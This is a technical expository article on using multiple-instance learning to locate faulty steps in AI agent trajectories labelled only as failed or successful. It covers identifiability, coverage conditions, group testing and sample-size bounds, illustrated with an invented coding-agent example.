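# Multiple-instance learning as a model of trajectories labelled only as failed or successful

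## What does it mean to treat a failed trajectory as a bag of steps?

Multiple-instance learning is a form of machine learning in which each label applies to a group of items, called a bag, and the individual items, called instances, have no labels. For example, a photograph tagged "waterfall" is a bag of image regions, and the tag doesn't show which region contains the water. The method dates to work on drug design in the 1990s, and researchers have more recently applied it to language models. There the bag is a trajectory, the full sequence of steps a model takes on one task, and the label records only whether the task failed or succeeded.

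Labelling a whole trajectory as failed or successful takes little effort. An agent, which is a language model that acts by running commands or clicking through web pages, leaves a result that a test suite or a human reader can often check without going through the steps. Finding the step that spoiled the result is harder. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, write that an expert can take hours to trace a single failed trajectory, and that later steps sometimes obscure an early mistake by partly repairing it. Later steps can also look worse than the mistake itself. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, describe a run in which the agent made a wrong click at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant page. Its attempts to recover over the following steps went off course again, and an observer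 who looks for the most conspicuous trouble may well pick one of those steps.

Localization means identifying which step, or which type of step, is at fault. Multiple-instance learning is one way to attempt this using only whole-trajectory labels, by comparing many failed and successful trajectories.

### The drug-activity problem of 1997

Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997) named the problem in *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*. They introduce it with a locksmith who wants to know what shape a key must have to open a certain supply room. Every member of staff has such a key, but they hand over their whole key chains and won't say which key it is. The locksmith has no access to the door, so he can only compare the chains.

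Their real concern was chemistry. A drug molecule works by fitting into a cavity, the binding site, on a much larger molecule. The drug molecule can take many shapes by rotating some of its internal bonds, and it binds if at least one of these shapes fits. A chemist can measure whether a molecule binds, but not which shape fits. So the molecule is the bag and its shapes are the instances. Unlike the locksmith, the chemist also has examples of molecules that do not bind, so none of their shapes can fit. The locksmith's equivalent would be key chains from people who work in another building.

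To test their methods, they assembled two data sets of molecules that human judges had classed as smelling of musk or not. The smaller set had 92 molecules with 476 shapes in total, and the larger had 102 molecules with 6,598 shapes, about 65 per molecule. On the larger set, their best algorithm, which tries to pick out the responsible shape in each musk molecule, classified 89.2% of the molecules correctly in cross-validation. C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees, ignored the ambiguity and reached 58.8%, less than the 61.8% that would come from labelling every molecule a non-musk.

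### The rule, and its translation to trajectories

Write B for a bag with instances x₁ to xₙ, and y for a label that is 1 when positive and 0 when negative. The rule behind the musk problem is then

y(B) = max{y(x₁), …, y(xₙ)}.

A bag is positive if and only if at least one of its instances is positive. Foulds and Frank call this the standard assumption in their 2010 survey, *A Review of Multi-Instance Learning Assumptions*, and write it as a logical OR over the hidden labels of the instances.

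The maximum puts no limit on how many instances are positive. A molecule with five binding shapes is as active as a molecule with one. A less obvious feature is that an instance's label depends on the instance alone. Dietterich and colleagues use a function g that takes the description of a single shape and returns 1 or 0, so two shapes with the same description get the same label whichever molecules they belong to. This is what allows evidence to pass from one bag to another. A candidate for g is consistent with the data if it gives 0 to every instance of every negative bag and 1 to at least one instance of every positive bag. (Their vocabulary can mislead a modern reader, since they call all the shapes of an active molecule "positive instances", including those that do nothing. Foulds and Frank keep the word for instances whose own hidden label is positive, and that is the sense to bear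 in mind.)

When the bags are trajectories, a positive step is a faulty one. A failed trajectory is a positive bag, with at least one faulty step, and a successful trajectory is a negative bag, with none. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to mathematical reasoning, where a wrong final answer makes the trajectory positive.

Foulds and Frank warn that swapping the labels changes what the rule means. It is easy to swap them by mistake, because work on process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning, often labels a correct step 1, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) does. With those labels, the maximum has to become a minimum, since a chain is correct only if every step in it is correct. Keeping the maximum would mean that a run succeeds if any one of its steps is good.

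The standard assumption implies that every failed run contains a step that is faulty in itself, and that successful runs contain no faulty steps. For agents, both claims are open to doubt. Foulds and Frank give an example from image recognition where the equivalent of the first claim is false, since a beach scene needs both sand and water, and no single region makes it a beach. A run that fails only because of the combination of two steps, each harmless on its own, would be the same kind of case. The second claim is doubtful because agents typically repair their own errors, as *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) points out. Yeh and colleagues count an erroneous step as contributing to failure only if no later step corrects it, which would avoid this second problem. But a step's label then depends on what comes after it, so no function g can determine the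 label from the step alone.

If we accept both claims, a successful trajectory shows that every step in it is clean, while a failed one shows only that at least one of its steps is faulty. The label gives no reason to suspect one step of a failed trajectory more than another. A longer success is therefore more informative, because it shows that more steps are clean, but a longer failure is less informative, because there are more steps that could be faulty.

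### What counts as an instance

A molecule's shapes are ready-made instances, but a trajectory can be divided into instances in more than one way, and the choice determines what the standard assumption means. *SafeMIL* (2025), a paper on learning safe behaviour from trajectories marked as non-preferred, defines a bag's instances as "neither dependent nor ordered". An agent's steps are both dependent and ordered, because the agent chooses each one based on what has happened so far.

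The most direct choice of instance is the single step, with its particular command, arguments and output. This assumes that a step's content alone determines whether it is faulty, regardless of its position in the run or what came before. Two steps are almost never identical, so a clean step in one run provides evidence about a step in another only if some learned measure treats them as similar. In practice, researchers often include context in how they represent each step. Yeh and colleagues, for example, score individual steps but represent each one by a language model's internal activations for that step given everything that preceded it.

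Another choice is the step type, a class of steps treated as the same. This assumes that a type is either always faulty or never faulty, regardless of order and of any context its definition leaves out. "Delete a file" is therefore a poor type, since deleting is often fine, and "delete a file without a backup" is a better one. In return, evidence from one run applies to the others, so a type that occurs in any successful run can be ruled out as faulty in all of them. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) similarly compares which agents and actions occur across repeated runs of one task. Under the maximum, how often a type occurs within a run makes no difference. *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* likewise counts each action at most once per run.

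The remaining choice is the prefix, the task plus all steps up to a given point. A run of four steps has four prefixes, each containing the one before. This choice keeps all the context and order, but it assumes that an error, once made, stays. A prefix is positive if it contains an error anywhere, so the labels along a trajectory can go from 0 to 1 but never back, and the first positive prefix ends at the first faulty step. Jia and colleagues choose prefixes because later steps of an argument inherit an earlier error, which makes it unclear what it would mean for a later step to be correct by itself. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* gives much the same reason for recording only the position of the first error. One oddity is that the last prefix is the whole trajectory, so its label always equals the label of the bag.

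### Four runs of a coding agent

The example from here on is an invented coding agent with six types of step: read a file, search, edit, test, delete and overwrite. Someone has recorded four of its runs, two successes and two failures, and wants to know which types are faulty. Any combination of types could be faulty, so there are 2⁶ = 64 candidate answers, from none of them to all of them. The table adds the runs one at a time and counts the candidates that still agree with every label so far.

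| Trajectory | Outcome | What follows | Candidates left, of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {read, edit, test} | success | read, edit and test are clean | 8 |
| {read, search, edit} | success | search is clean as well | 4 |
| {read, delete, overwrite, test} | failure | delete or overwrite is faulty, or both are | 3 |
| {search, delete, overwrite} | failure | the same again | 3 |

The successful runs show that four of the step types are not faulty. Each failure then implies only that delete, overwrite or both are faulty, and the last run adds no information. Three fault sets remain: delete alone, overwrite alone, or both. A fault set is a set of step types that, if faulty, would explain every observed label.

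The successes also narrow the candidates far more than the failures do. The two successes alone cut the 64 candidates to 4, whereas the two failures alone would have left 54, because there are so many ways for each run to contain at least one faulty type.

All this depends on using step types as the instances. Suppose instead that the instances are prefixes, that the agent took its steps in the order the table lists them, and that we count a prefix as free of errors only if an identical one appears in a successful run. Both successes begin with read, so the first prefix of the first failure counts as free of errors. No other prefix of that run has a match, so the first error could be the delete, the overwrite or even the test, which might be a bad idea after a deletion. The other failure starts with a search, and no successful run does, so any of its three steps could be the first error.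 A learned model could do better by treating similar prefixes alike, but it would have to learn which differences between them matter.

### Predicting a failure and locating it

One might use such data to learn a rule that predicts the label of a whole trajectory, or to localize failure to single steps. The natural measure of the rule is the bag error, the rate of wrong predictions about trajectories. Localization requires the step error, the rate of wrong predictions about single steps. *SafeMIL* lists the two as the main tasks of the field, calling them bag-level and instance-level classification.

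Much of the classical literature is about predicting labels for bags. Foulds and Frank define the task as predicting the labels of future bags, and mention in a footnote that instance labels can matter in their own right. Sabato and Tishby (2011), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, prove results only for bags and say they do not try to classify single instances. This made sense for drug design, where a chemist wants to know which molecules are worth synthesising. The 89.2% on the musk data is also a result for molecules. Nobody could check whether the algorithm had picked the right shapes, because nobody knew what the binding site looked like.

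Someone debugging an agent already knows that the run failed, so predicting the label helps little. They need to find the fault. Yeh and colleagues make this point about anomaly detection, where a verdict on the whole trajectory doesn't show where the failure occurred. A theorem or benchmark score about bags therefore needs further argument before it supports any claim about steps.

The coding agent shows how much bag error and step error can differ. If delete is the only faulty type but a learner picks overwrite, the learner still predicts all four outcomes correctly, for a bag error of zero. It misclassifies 4 of the 13 steps, the two deletions and the two overwrites, for a step error of 31%, and in both failed runs it identifies the wrong step as faulty. Sabato and Tishby give a more extreme case, in which every bag contains one positive and one negative instance. Every label is then positive,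 so a learner that sees only the labels cannot tell the two kinds of instance apart. The coding agent's labels are more informative because they rule out four of the six types, but they cannot separate delete from overwrite until a run contains one without the other.

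## When do trajectory labels determine which step is at fault?

The four runs of the coding agent left three possible fault sets: delete, overwrite, or both. If a fifth run, {read, overwrite, test}, succeeds, then overwrite is not at fault. Delete alone must explain the two failures, so only one of the 64 candidate sets remains.

If the fifth run had failed, overwrite would have to be faulty, because earlier successes had already ruled out read and test. Delete might be faulty too, and finding out would take a run with a deletion and no overwrite.

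The agent may never produce such a run. If it always deletes and overwrites together, a million runs leave the same three candidates as four did. A fault set is identifiable when it is the only one that fits the labels of all the runs the agent could produce, so that unlimited labelled runs would leave a single answer. Whether it is identifiable depends on the agent's habits, particularly which steps it takes in the same run. A better algorithm doesn't help, because the remaining candidates predict the same labels. Some types can be identifiable while others are not. In the example, the agent's first two successes showed that four of the six types were not at fault.

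For step types there is an exact test. Leaving aside types that never occur, the labels determine the fault set if and only if

- every clean type occurs in some successful run, and
- every faulty type occurs in some failed run that contains no other faulty type.

Trajectory labels determine the fault set if every clean type occurs in some successful run and every faulty type is the only faulty type in some failed run. Any fault set that fits the labels must then exclude every clean type, because each occurs in a success, and include every faulty type, because each is the only possible explanation for some failure. If either condition fails, a second fault set fits the labels equally well. A clean type that occurs only in failed runs can be added to the true fault set without changing any label, and a faulty type that always occurs with another faulty type can be removed without changing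 any label.

### Clean steps that occur only in failures

In Sabato and Tishby's counterexample, every bag contains one faulty and one clean instance. This completely violates the requirement on clean types, since there are no successful runs. A learner could swap the two kinds and have zero bag error but 100% step error. An agent that fails every task in a benchmark produces similar data. Doran and Ray (2014) remark in *Learning Instance Concepts from Multiple-Instance Data with Bags as Distributions* that learning from positive bags alone is essentially unsupervised.

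Even many successful trajectories may not show which step is at fault. Doran and Ray imagine someone who has to work out what makes certain photographs interesting. The interesting ones contain a spoon, but spoons and forks always appear together, so no number of photographs without cutlery will show whether the spoon or the fork matters.

The same problem arises if only one of the two objects always appears with the other. Suppose spoons often appear alone, while forks still appear only with spoons. The photographs with a lone spoon show that spoons matter, but forks might matter too, because no uninteresting photograph contains one. In an agent's runs, the symptoms of a fault are like the forks. If the coding agent looks for missing files only after a deletion has removed one, the search is harmless, but it occurs only in failed runs, so the labels can't rule it out as a fault. Nor can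 they rule out the recovery steps of the web agent that made a wrong click at step 12, if it takes those steps only after going wrong.

In the reverse case, a faulty step type always occurs with a particular clean type, as when an agent always reads a file before deleting one. Trajectory labels can still determine which type is at fault, provided that the clean type also occurs in successful runs.

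### Faults that hide behind other faults

A run with two faults has the same label as a run with one, so one fault can mask another. Suppose that delete and overwrite are both faulty, and that the agent sometimes deletes without overwriting but never overwrites without deleting. The runs with only a deletion show that delete is faulty. The labels can't show whether overwrite is also faulty, because every run that contains it also contains a deletion and would have failed anyway.

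This masking matters for repairing the agent, though not for predicting failures. The developer can identify the second fault from the labels only after making the deletions safe, when the runs that contain an overwrite still fail. Masking therefore adds a round of debugging, whereas a clean step that occurs only in failures may lead the developer to change something that worked.

We can find masked faults if we assume that every clean type occurs in some successful run. Any type that never occurs in one must then be faulty, even if another fault masks it. The fault set is therefore the set of types missing from all successful runs, which is the largest set that fits the labels. Doran and Ray's main theorem relies on a similar strategy, which considers only rules that flag nothing in negative bags and picks the one that flags the most instances in positive bags. Similarly, the training loss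 of Jia and colleagues falls when the score of a faulty step rises to 1, even if another fault already explains the failure.

For the coding agent, the largest fault set that fitted the first four runs was {delete, overwrite}, but the fifth run showed that overwrite was clean. A type's absence from the successes is weak evidence that it is faulty until there have been enough successes that a clean type would probably have appeared in one.

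### The coverage condition

How often must clean steps turn up in successful runs? Jia and colleagues answer with a single number, M. Let S be any set of clean instances that has some chance of occurring. Their condition is that, for every such S,

P(a run fails and contains a member of S) / P(a run succeeds and contains a member of S) ≤ M.

They call this the M-assumption, though "coverage condition" is a more descriptive name. The ratio is easier to interpret as a success rate. Let a be its numerator and b its denominator. A run that contains a member of S succeeds with probability b/(a + b), which is at least 1/(1 + M) because a is at most Mb. So for any set S of clean steps, runs that contain a member of S succeed at least 10% of the time if M is 9, and at least 1% of the time if M is 99.

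If we treat the coding agent's five runs as everything it ever does, overwrite is the worst case. It occurs in two failures and one success, so M is 2, and a run with an overwrite succeeds one time in three. Before the fifth run, overwrite had occurred in two failures and no successes, so no M would have been large enough.

The condition covers sets of steps as well as single steps, which makes it more demanding. For example, suppose an agent has ten clean step types and one faulty type. It succeeds in 10% of its runs, and each success contains all ten clean types. Each failure contains the faulty type and just one clean type, with all ten equally common. Any single clean type then appears in a failure in 9% of runs and in a success in 10%, a comfortably low ratio of 0.9. But at least one of the ten appears in a failure in 90% of runs and in a success in 10%, so the ratio for the whole set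 is 9. The condition also needs to cover sets because hardly any step occurs twice when steps are free text, so a condition on single steps would apply to almost nothing.

Taking S to be all clean steps gives a lower bound on M, because almost every failed run contains a clean step. An agent that succeeds in 5% of its runs has an M of at least about 19. Jia and colleagues train some of their models on 30,000 mathematical solutions, half of which contain an error, and this balance keeps the ratio for the set of all clean steps at 1 or below. Smaller sets can have a much higher ratio. Discarding surplus failures at random lowers M, but it doesn't help with a clean step that never occurs in a success.

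Jia and colleagues describe the assumption as mild. That seems fair for a model that solves most of its problems in varied ways. It is less fair for an agent on tasks near the limit of its abilities, where successes are rare and tend to follow the same few paths. These are often the tasks where someone most wants to know what went wrong.

### What coverage demands of prefixes

Jia and colleagues use prefixes as instances, and a run contains a prefix only if the run begins with that prefix. Coverage then requires the agent to succeed at least 1/(1 + M) of the time from each point it has reached without an error. Because a prefix includes the task, the condition fails if the agent never solves a task but begins even one attempt at it with a correct step.

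Long tasks are a problem even when the agent can solve them. Suppose the agent has a 5% chance of making an error at each step, independent of earlier steps. After a correct first step in a 20-step task, its chance of completing the remaining 19 steps without error is 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%. In a 100-step task, the chance is 0.95⁹⁹, or about 0.6%, which requires an M of roughly 160.

Masking is also unavoidable with prefixes. An error carries over to every longer prefix, so a faulty prefix is never the only one in its run unless it is the complete trajectory. The labels alone are always compatible with every failed run having gone wrong only at its last step. To place the error earlier, a learner needs the coverage condition, which implies that the error occurred at the first point from which the agent never succeeds.

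But an agent may have made no mistake so far and still never succeed from that point. Suppose a model always sets up a certain kind of equation correctly and then always gets a sign wrong in solving it. Every run that begins with the correct equation fails, just as it would if the equation were wrong. A learner that assumes the coverage condition holds will mark the equation as the error, one step too early. Jia and colleagues criticise earlier methods for this kind of confusion. Those methods score a step by how often sampled continuations from it reach the right answer, so the score reflects later success rather than the step's own correctness. The criticism is reasonable, but where coverage fails, no method can tell from trajectory labels alone whether the model has already made a mistake or is about to make one. A learner could still identify the faulty step if it recognised the equation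 as similar to correct ones in problems the model did solve.

### How far a low bag error limits the step error

A developer can measure bag error by testing a classifier on runs it has not seen. If the coverage condition holds, bag error also limits one kind of step error.

Suppose a classifier flags individual steps as faulty and predicts failure whenever it flags at least one. Let e be its bag error, and let S be the set of clean steps that it wrongly flags. The classifier wrongly predicts failure for every successful trajectory that contains a step in S, so these trajectories make up at most a fraction e of the total. By the coverage condition, failed trajectories that contain a step in S are at most M times as common, so they make up at most Me. In total, wrongly flagged clean steps occur in at most (1 + M)e of all trajectories. With a bag error of 1% and an M of 9, the bound is 10%.

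This bound is less reassuring when the agent rarely fails. A developer looks for faults only in failed runs, and failed runs with a wrongly flagged step can make up as much as Me = 9% of all trajectories. If the agent fails in 20% of its runs, the bound allows a false flag in up to 9/20, or 45%, of the failures. However, the argument counts only the classifier's errors on successful runs, so a classifier that never raises a false alarm on a success flags no clean step in any run, except steps that have no chance of occurring.

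The coverage condition is essential here. After the coding agent's first four runs, no M was large enough to satisfy it, so a learner could mark overwrite as the faulty step and still classify every trajectory correctly.

No such bound exists for the faults that a classifier misses. When a run contains two faulty steps, flagging either one is enough to predict the failure. If one type of faulty step occurs only in runs that also contain another type, a classifier can miss the first type every time and still have a bag error of zero. The coverage condition does not prevent this because it concerns only clean steps.

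To limit missed faults, we would need a separate condition that limits masking. Suppose that, for any set of faulty steps, at least a fraction q of the runs containing a step from the set have no other faulty steps outside it. Suppose also that the classifier flags no clean steps. Then every run whose only faults are missed is a bag error, so if the bag error rate is e, missed faults occur in at most e/q of all runs. If q is one half and e is 1%, this limit is 2%. When the instances are prefixes, masking is so common that q can easily be zero.

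### Conditions from neighbouring theories

Twelve years earlier, Doran and Ray had found a condition closely related to the coverage condition. In their model, a bag is a probability distribution over instances, and the data are samples from it. This model suits molecules, which keep changing shape and spend more time in some shapes than in others. It also allows a positive bag to produce a sample with no positive instance, as when the log of a failed run happens to omit the faulty step.

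Their condition is that, for some γ above zero, every clean instance comes from a negative bag with probability at least γ. For trajectories, suppose we draw a run at random and then draw one of its steps. Whichever clean step we draw, the run it came from must be a success with probability at least γ. When runs have at most N steps, this condition and Jia and colleagues' condition imply each other, although the odds of failure to success that they permit can differ by a factor of up to N. The odds differ because Jia and colleagues count every run that contains a given step, while a random draw from a long run usually picks a different step.

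The proof labels each drawn step with the outcome of its run. Faulty steps always get the right label, because they occur only in failed runs, while clean steps get the wrong label at most 1 − γ of the time. Existing theorems show that learning is still possible under this one-sided noise as long as its rate is below 1. The result places no restriction on how the steps of a run depend on one another. *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions*, which presents the same results, describes them as the first positive ones about learning to label instances since work by Blum and Kalai in 1998.

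Several well-known proofs show that learning from bags can be intractable. Doran and Ray observe that all the proofs they examine construct bags in which some clean instances occur only in positive bags, and they conjecture that this is what makes the general problem hard. If they're right, without coverage the answer may be ambiguous and also take too much computation to find. They concede that their own strategy might still be hard to compute for some kinds of rule.

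### Ambiguous labels for single steps

Another theory starts from a single item that comes with several possible labels, one of which is correct. Liu and Dietterich (2014), in *Learnability of the Superset Label Learning Problem*, ask when a classifier can learn from such data. Predicting a label outside the item's set is a "superset error", the only kind of error a learner can observe. They use Cour, Sapp and Taskar's ambiguity degree, which bounds the probability that a particular wrong label appears in an item's set. If the ambiguity degree is below 1, every wrong label is sometimes absent, so a learner can eventually rule it out.

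In these terms, a step in a successful run has one possible label, clean, and a step in a failed run has two, clean and faulty. The possible labels of a clean step include the wrong label "faulty" whenever its run fails, so an ambiguity degree below 1 limits how often that happens, much like Doran and Ray's condition. The possible labels of a faulty step always include the wrong label "clean". The ambiguity degree is therefore 1 if there are any faulty steps, and a classifier that calls every step clean makes no superset errors.

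This translation considers each step separately, so it loses the fact that a failed run must contain at least one fault. A theory for trajectories therefore has to treat the whole run as a unit. Liu and Dietterich do give conditions for bags as well as for independent items, for the case where some classifier the learner can choose makes no errors.

In *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023) treat each group of items as a unit. A known rule maps the hidden labels of a group's n items to one visible label, such as the sum of two handwritten digits, and the learner has to work out how to classify the individual items. Wang et al. ask when the learner can do this for every distribution of items, assuming the items in a group are drawn independently.

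Wang and colleagues derive their condition from a worst case in which the same item fills every position. If the learner has the wrong label for this item, it is wrong in all n positions at once, and it can detect the error only if the visible label changes. So whenever every label in a group changes from one value to another, such as from all 0s to all 1s, the rule's output must change too. They call this condition unambiguity and prove that it is necessary and sufficient. Exclusive or, which reports whether two labels differ, does not satisfy it, because two 0s and two 1s both give "no difference". Addition does, and so does the OR rule for trajectories, since an all-clean run succeeds and an all-faulty run fails.

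Unambiguity gives only a weak guarantee: the error on steps is at most on the order of the n-th root of the error on runs, where n is the number of steps per run. For runs of ten steps and a run error of 1%, the tenth root is 0.63, which is too large to be useful. The bound is weak because of masking, since detecting one fault is enough to label a run as failed even if the classifier misses the others. Suppose every step is faulty and a classifier misses each fault independently with probability 0.63. It predicts success only if it misses all ten, which happens with probability 0.63¹⁰, or about 1%. It therefore labels 99% of the runs correctly while missing most of the faults. No useful agent would fail at every step, but the bound has to hold for every distribution, including this one.

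Wang and colleagues get a much better result, with the two errors roughly proportional, when changing the hidden label at some position in the group always changes the visible label. Addition has this property, but OR lacks it because adding another fault to a failed run doesn't change the run's visible label.

Much of this theory depends on assuming that the steps of a run are independent. If steps were drawn independently from a mixture of clean and faulty ones, any clean step would sometimes occur in a run with no faults, and therefore in a success, so Sabato and Tishby's counterexample could not arise. Blum and Kalai's 1998 result also assumes independence, which Sabato and Tishby call "very limiting". The assumption is plainly false for agents, because each step depends on the ones before it.

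### Identifying causes instead of labels

The literature on bags also uses "identifiable" in another sense. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Instance Causal Representation Learning for Instance Label Prediction and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, assume that hidden factors generate each instance, and that some of these factors determine the instance's label while others come from the bag. In a tissue sample, for example, whether a cell is cancerous is a property of the cell, but the staining is a property of the whole slide. For an agent, the kind of command might be a property of the step, and the project's programming language a property of the run.

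Under the theorem, a learner can recover the hidden factors, up to reordering and a separate transformation of each one, if the bags differ from one another in enough ways. The theorem also requires assumptions about the mathematical form of the factors' distribution, and different factors must never generate the same noise-free instance. The paper explains why the bags help by comparing them to different lighting conditions for the same object.

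Recovering the factors does not by itself recover the labels. In the coding agent example, we already knew each step's type, which was all that could matter about it, yet we could not choose between delete and overwrite when they always occurred together. The theorem gives a better description of the steps, so that evidence about one step carries over to similar steps in other runs. Zhang and colleagues then use the bag labels to separate the factors that determine instance labels from the rest, and that stage faces the same obstacles as before.

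### Step types that are too fine or too coarse

Coverage depends on how we define step types. If the definition includes every argument and every line of output, almost every step has its own type. A clean step in a failed run then almost never has a match in a successful run that would rule it out, so nearly every step of every failed run remains a suspect. Collecting more runs doesn't help, because the new steps rarely match the old ones and each new failed run adds more suspects.

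Merging types improves coverage until it mixes clean steps with faulty ones. Suppose the coding agent makes a sixth run, {read, delete, edit}, and succeeds because it made a backup first. If "delete" covers deletions with and without a backup, this success marks both kinds as clean. All six types have now occurred in a successful run, so none of the 64 candidates fits all six runs. A developer who keeps track of the candidates would at least notice the contradiction. Without the fifth run they might not, because overwrite would not yet be marked clean and would be wrongly blamed for both failures.

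Splitting delete into two types, with and without a backup, resolves the contradiction, as long as the logs record whether there was a backup. Showing that "delete with a backup" is not at fault then requires successful trajectories that contain it, and so far there is one.

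## How many labelled trajectories are needed?

Even when unlimited labels would determine a single fault set, a developer has a limited number of runs. In a simple case, we can calculate how many are enough.

Suppose an agent has 200 step types and exactly one of them is faulty. Each type occurs in a run with probability 0.1, independently of the others, so a run contains about 20 types on average and succeeds 90% of the time. A run clears a particular clean type if it contains that type and succeeds, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. There are 199 clean types, so after n runs the expected number still under suspicion is

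199(1 − 0.09)ⁿ.

The expected number of clean types not yet ruled out is about 77 after 10 runs and about 2 after 50, and it falls below 0.05 after 88. The probability that any clean type remains can't exceed this expected number, so after 88 runs the faulty type is the only candidate left at least 95% of the time. This calculation uses only the successful runs, about 79 of the 88.

Failures help if the developer knows that exactly one type is faulty. Any type missing from a failed run must then be clean, because something else caused the failure. A run fails and lacks a given clean type with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. This doubles the chance of clearing the type to 0.18 per run, so about 42 runs are enough. One failure clears about 180 types, compared with about 20 for a success. In the coding agent's four runs, successes narrowed the candidates far more than failures did, because any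 number of types could be faulty.

A cleverer method could not do much better with the same runs. Identifying one of 200 types takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6, bits of information. An outcome that is a success 90% of the time provides at most 0.47 bits, because it is usually predictable. Reliable identification therefore takes at least 17 runs. Most of the gap between 17 and 42 is due to the runs rather than the method, because discarding every type that contradicts a label already uses all the information in the labels. Later outcomes add less than 0.47 bits each because most types have already been ruled out, which makes the outcomes easier to predict.

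### Waiting for a rare clean step

Real step types are not equally common. Suppose one clean type, such as restoring a file from a snapshot, appears in a successful run only once per thousand runs. The probability that it has not yet appeared in one after n runs is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% after about 3,000 runs. Clearing all of a hundred such types with the same confidence takes about 7,600 runs, thousands more than the common types need.

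A developer who knows that exactly one type is faulty doesn't have to wait, because the first failure without a snapshot clears the rare type. Without that knowledge, the rare type remains a suspect. The harm depends on how often the type occurs in failures, which the coverage condition limits. If M is 9, the type occurs in at most 9 failures per thousand runs, so a developer who wrongly blames it makes mistakes on at most 1% of runs, counting successes and failures together. Identifying every faulty type exactly can therefore take far more runs than keeping mistakes rare.

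### Group testing

Finding the faulty type among 200 is an instance of group testing, which dates from 1943. The US army was screening conscripts for syphilis, and Robert Dorfman proposed mixing blood samples from several men and testing them together. A negative result clears everyone in the pool, while a positive one shows that at least one man has the disease. In our terms, the men are step types, a pool is a run, and the test follows the standard assumption. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) surveys the mathematics that grew out of Dorfman's idea.

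The simplest decoding method clears every item that appears in a negative pool and calls all the others defective. We used it to arrive at 88 runs, and it doesn't require knowing how many types are faulty. Suppose k of K types are faulty and each type occurs in a run with probability p. A run clears a given clean type if that type occurs and all k faulty ones are absent, which has probability p(1 − p)ᵏ. The best choice of p is 1/(k + 1), which makes this probability about 1/(ek), where e is 2.718. About ek ln(K/0.05) runs then give 95% confidence. The number of runs grows as k log K, so doubling the number of step types adds only about two runs per faulty type.

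No decoding rule can improve much on this order when faulty types are rare. T runs have at most 2ᵀ possible patterns of outcomes, and identifying the fault set with certainty requires a different pattern for each possible set. For 10 faulty types among 200, there are about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ possible sets, so certainty takes at least 55 runs. Aldridge and colleagues give a version of this limit that allows for error, in which the probability of a correct answer is at most 2ᵀ divided by the number of possible sets. With 45 runs, that is below 0.2%. The limit holds even if someone chooses each run based on earlier outcomes.

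A laboratory experimenter can choose the size of the pools, but an agent's habits fix p, possibly at a poor value. With one faulty type, p = 0.5 would have cut the 88 runs to 29. With ten faulty types, p = 0.1 is close to ideal, and the simple rule needs about 230 runs. With twenty at the same p, only 12% of runs succeed and the rule needs about 670. Beyond that, each additional faulty type increases the number of runs needed by about 11%, so the growth is exponential. The number is higher still when types tend to occur together.

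Noisy labels are a more serious problem for the simple rule, because a weak test suite can pass a broken program. Suppose the suite records 5% of failures as successes. In the 200-type example, the rule wrongly clears the faulty type if even one run containing it is mislabelled this way. The chance of this is about 36% after 88 runs and 92% after 500, so collecting more data makes the rule less reliable. The same problem arises when an agent makes a faulty step and then repairs it, even if the label is accurate. Recording successes as failures does little harm. If the suite does this to 5% of successes, the rule needs 93 runs instead of 88.

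To handle false successes, a developer can compare how often each type's runs succeed instead of clearing a type after one success. In this example, the suite passes about 90% of the runs that contain a given clean type but only 5% of those that contain the faulty type. The comparison takes more runs, and some of the increase is unavoidable. If each label is wrong at random 11% of the time, it carries at most half a bit of information, which doubles the minimum number of runs.

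### When no step occurs twice

Counting types doesn't work if the steps are free text or a model's internal activations, because hardly any step recurs. The learner instead starts with a class of possible rules for labelling steps, such as all linear rules on certain features, and picks one that fits the labels of the runs. The more varied the rules in the class, the more likely a bad one is to fit by luck.

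For a finite class this takes only a few lines to quantify, and Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, give the argument for rules that check a chain of reasoning. Suppose a rule mispredicts at least a fraction ε of runs. It fits the labels of m random runs with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. If there are N rules, the probability that any such bad rule fits is at most N(1 − ε)ᵐ, which is below δ once

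m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Their labels also mark the first faulty step, but the same reasoning works for labels on whole runs. The 200-type example with exactly one faulty type has 200 possible rules. A rule that blames the wrong type mispredicts any run that contains either that type or the faulty one but not both, which happens in 18% of runs. With ε = 0.18 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 47 runs, close to the 42 from direct counting. If any combination of the 200 types could be faulty, there are 2²⁰⁰ rules, and reaching a bag error of 1% takes about 14,200 runs. Knowing that at most five types are faulty reduces this to about 2,500.

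An infinite class needs another measure of variety, usually the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the largest number of items that the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules that flag a step if it runs for longer than some threshold have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give a single step either label but can never flag the faster of two steps without also flagging the slower one. Linear rules on n features, with the boundary passing through the origin, have a VC dimension of n. The number of examples needed for an error rate of ε is roughly proportional to the VC dimension divided by ε.

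Each labelled example here is a whole run, so what matters is the VC dimension of the rules for runs. Sabato and Tishby bound it using the VC dimension d of the rules for steps. If runs have at most r steps, the VC dimension for runs, dᵣ, satisfies

dᵣ ≤ max{16, 2d log₂(2er)}.

With d = 10, the bound is about 162 for runs of up to 50 steps and 228 for runs of up to 500, so a tenfold increase in maximum length raises it by only 41%.

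The proof counts labellings. By the definition of dᵣ, there are dᵣ runs that the rules can label in all 2 to the power dᵣ ways. Two rules that disagree about a run must disagree about at least one of its steps, so the rules must label the steps of these runs in at least as many ways. The runs contain at most r × dᵣ steps in total. By a standard result called Sauer's lemma, a class with VC dimension d can label that many steps in at most (e r dᵣ/d)ᵈ ways. Therefore

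2^(dᵣ) ≤ (e r dᵣ/d)ᵈ.

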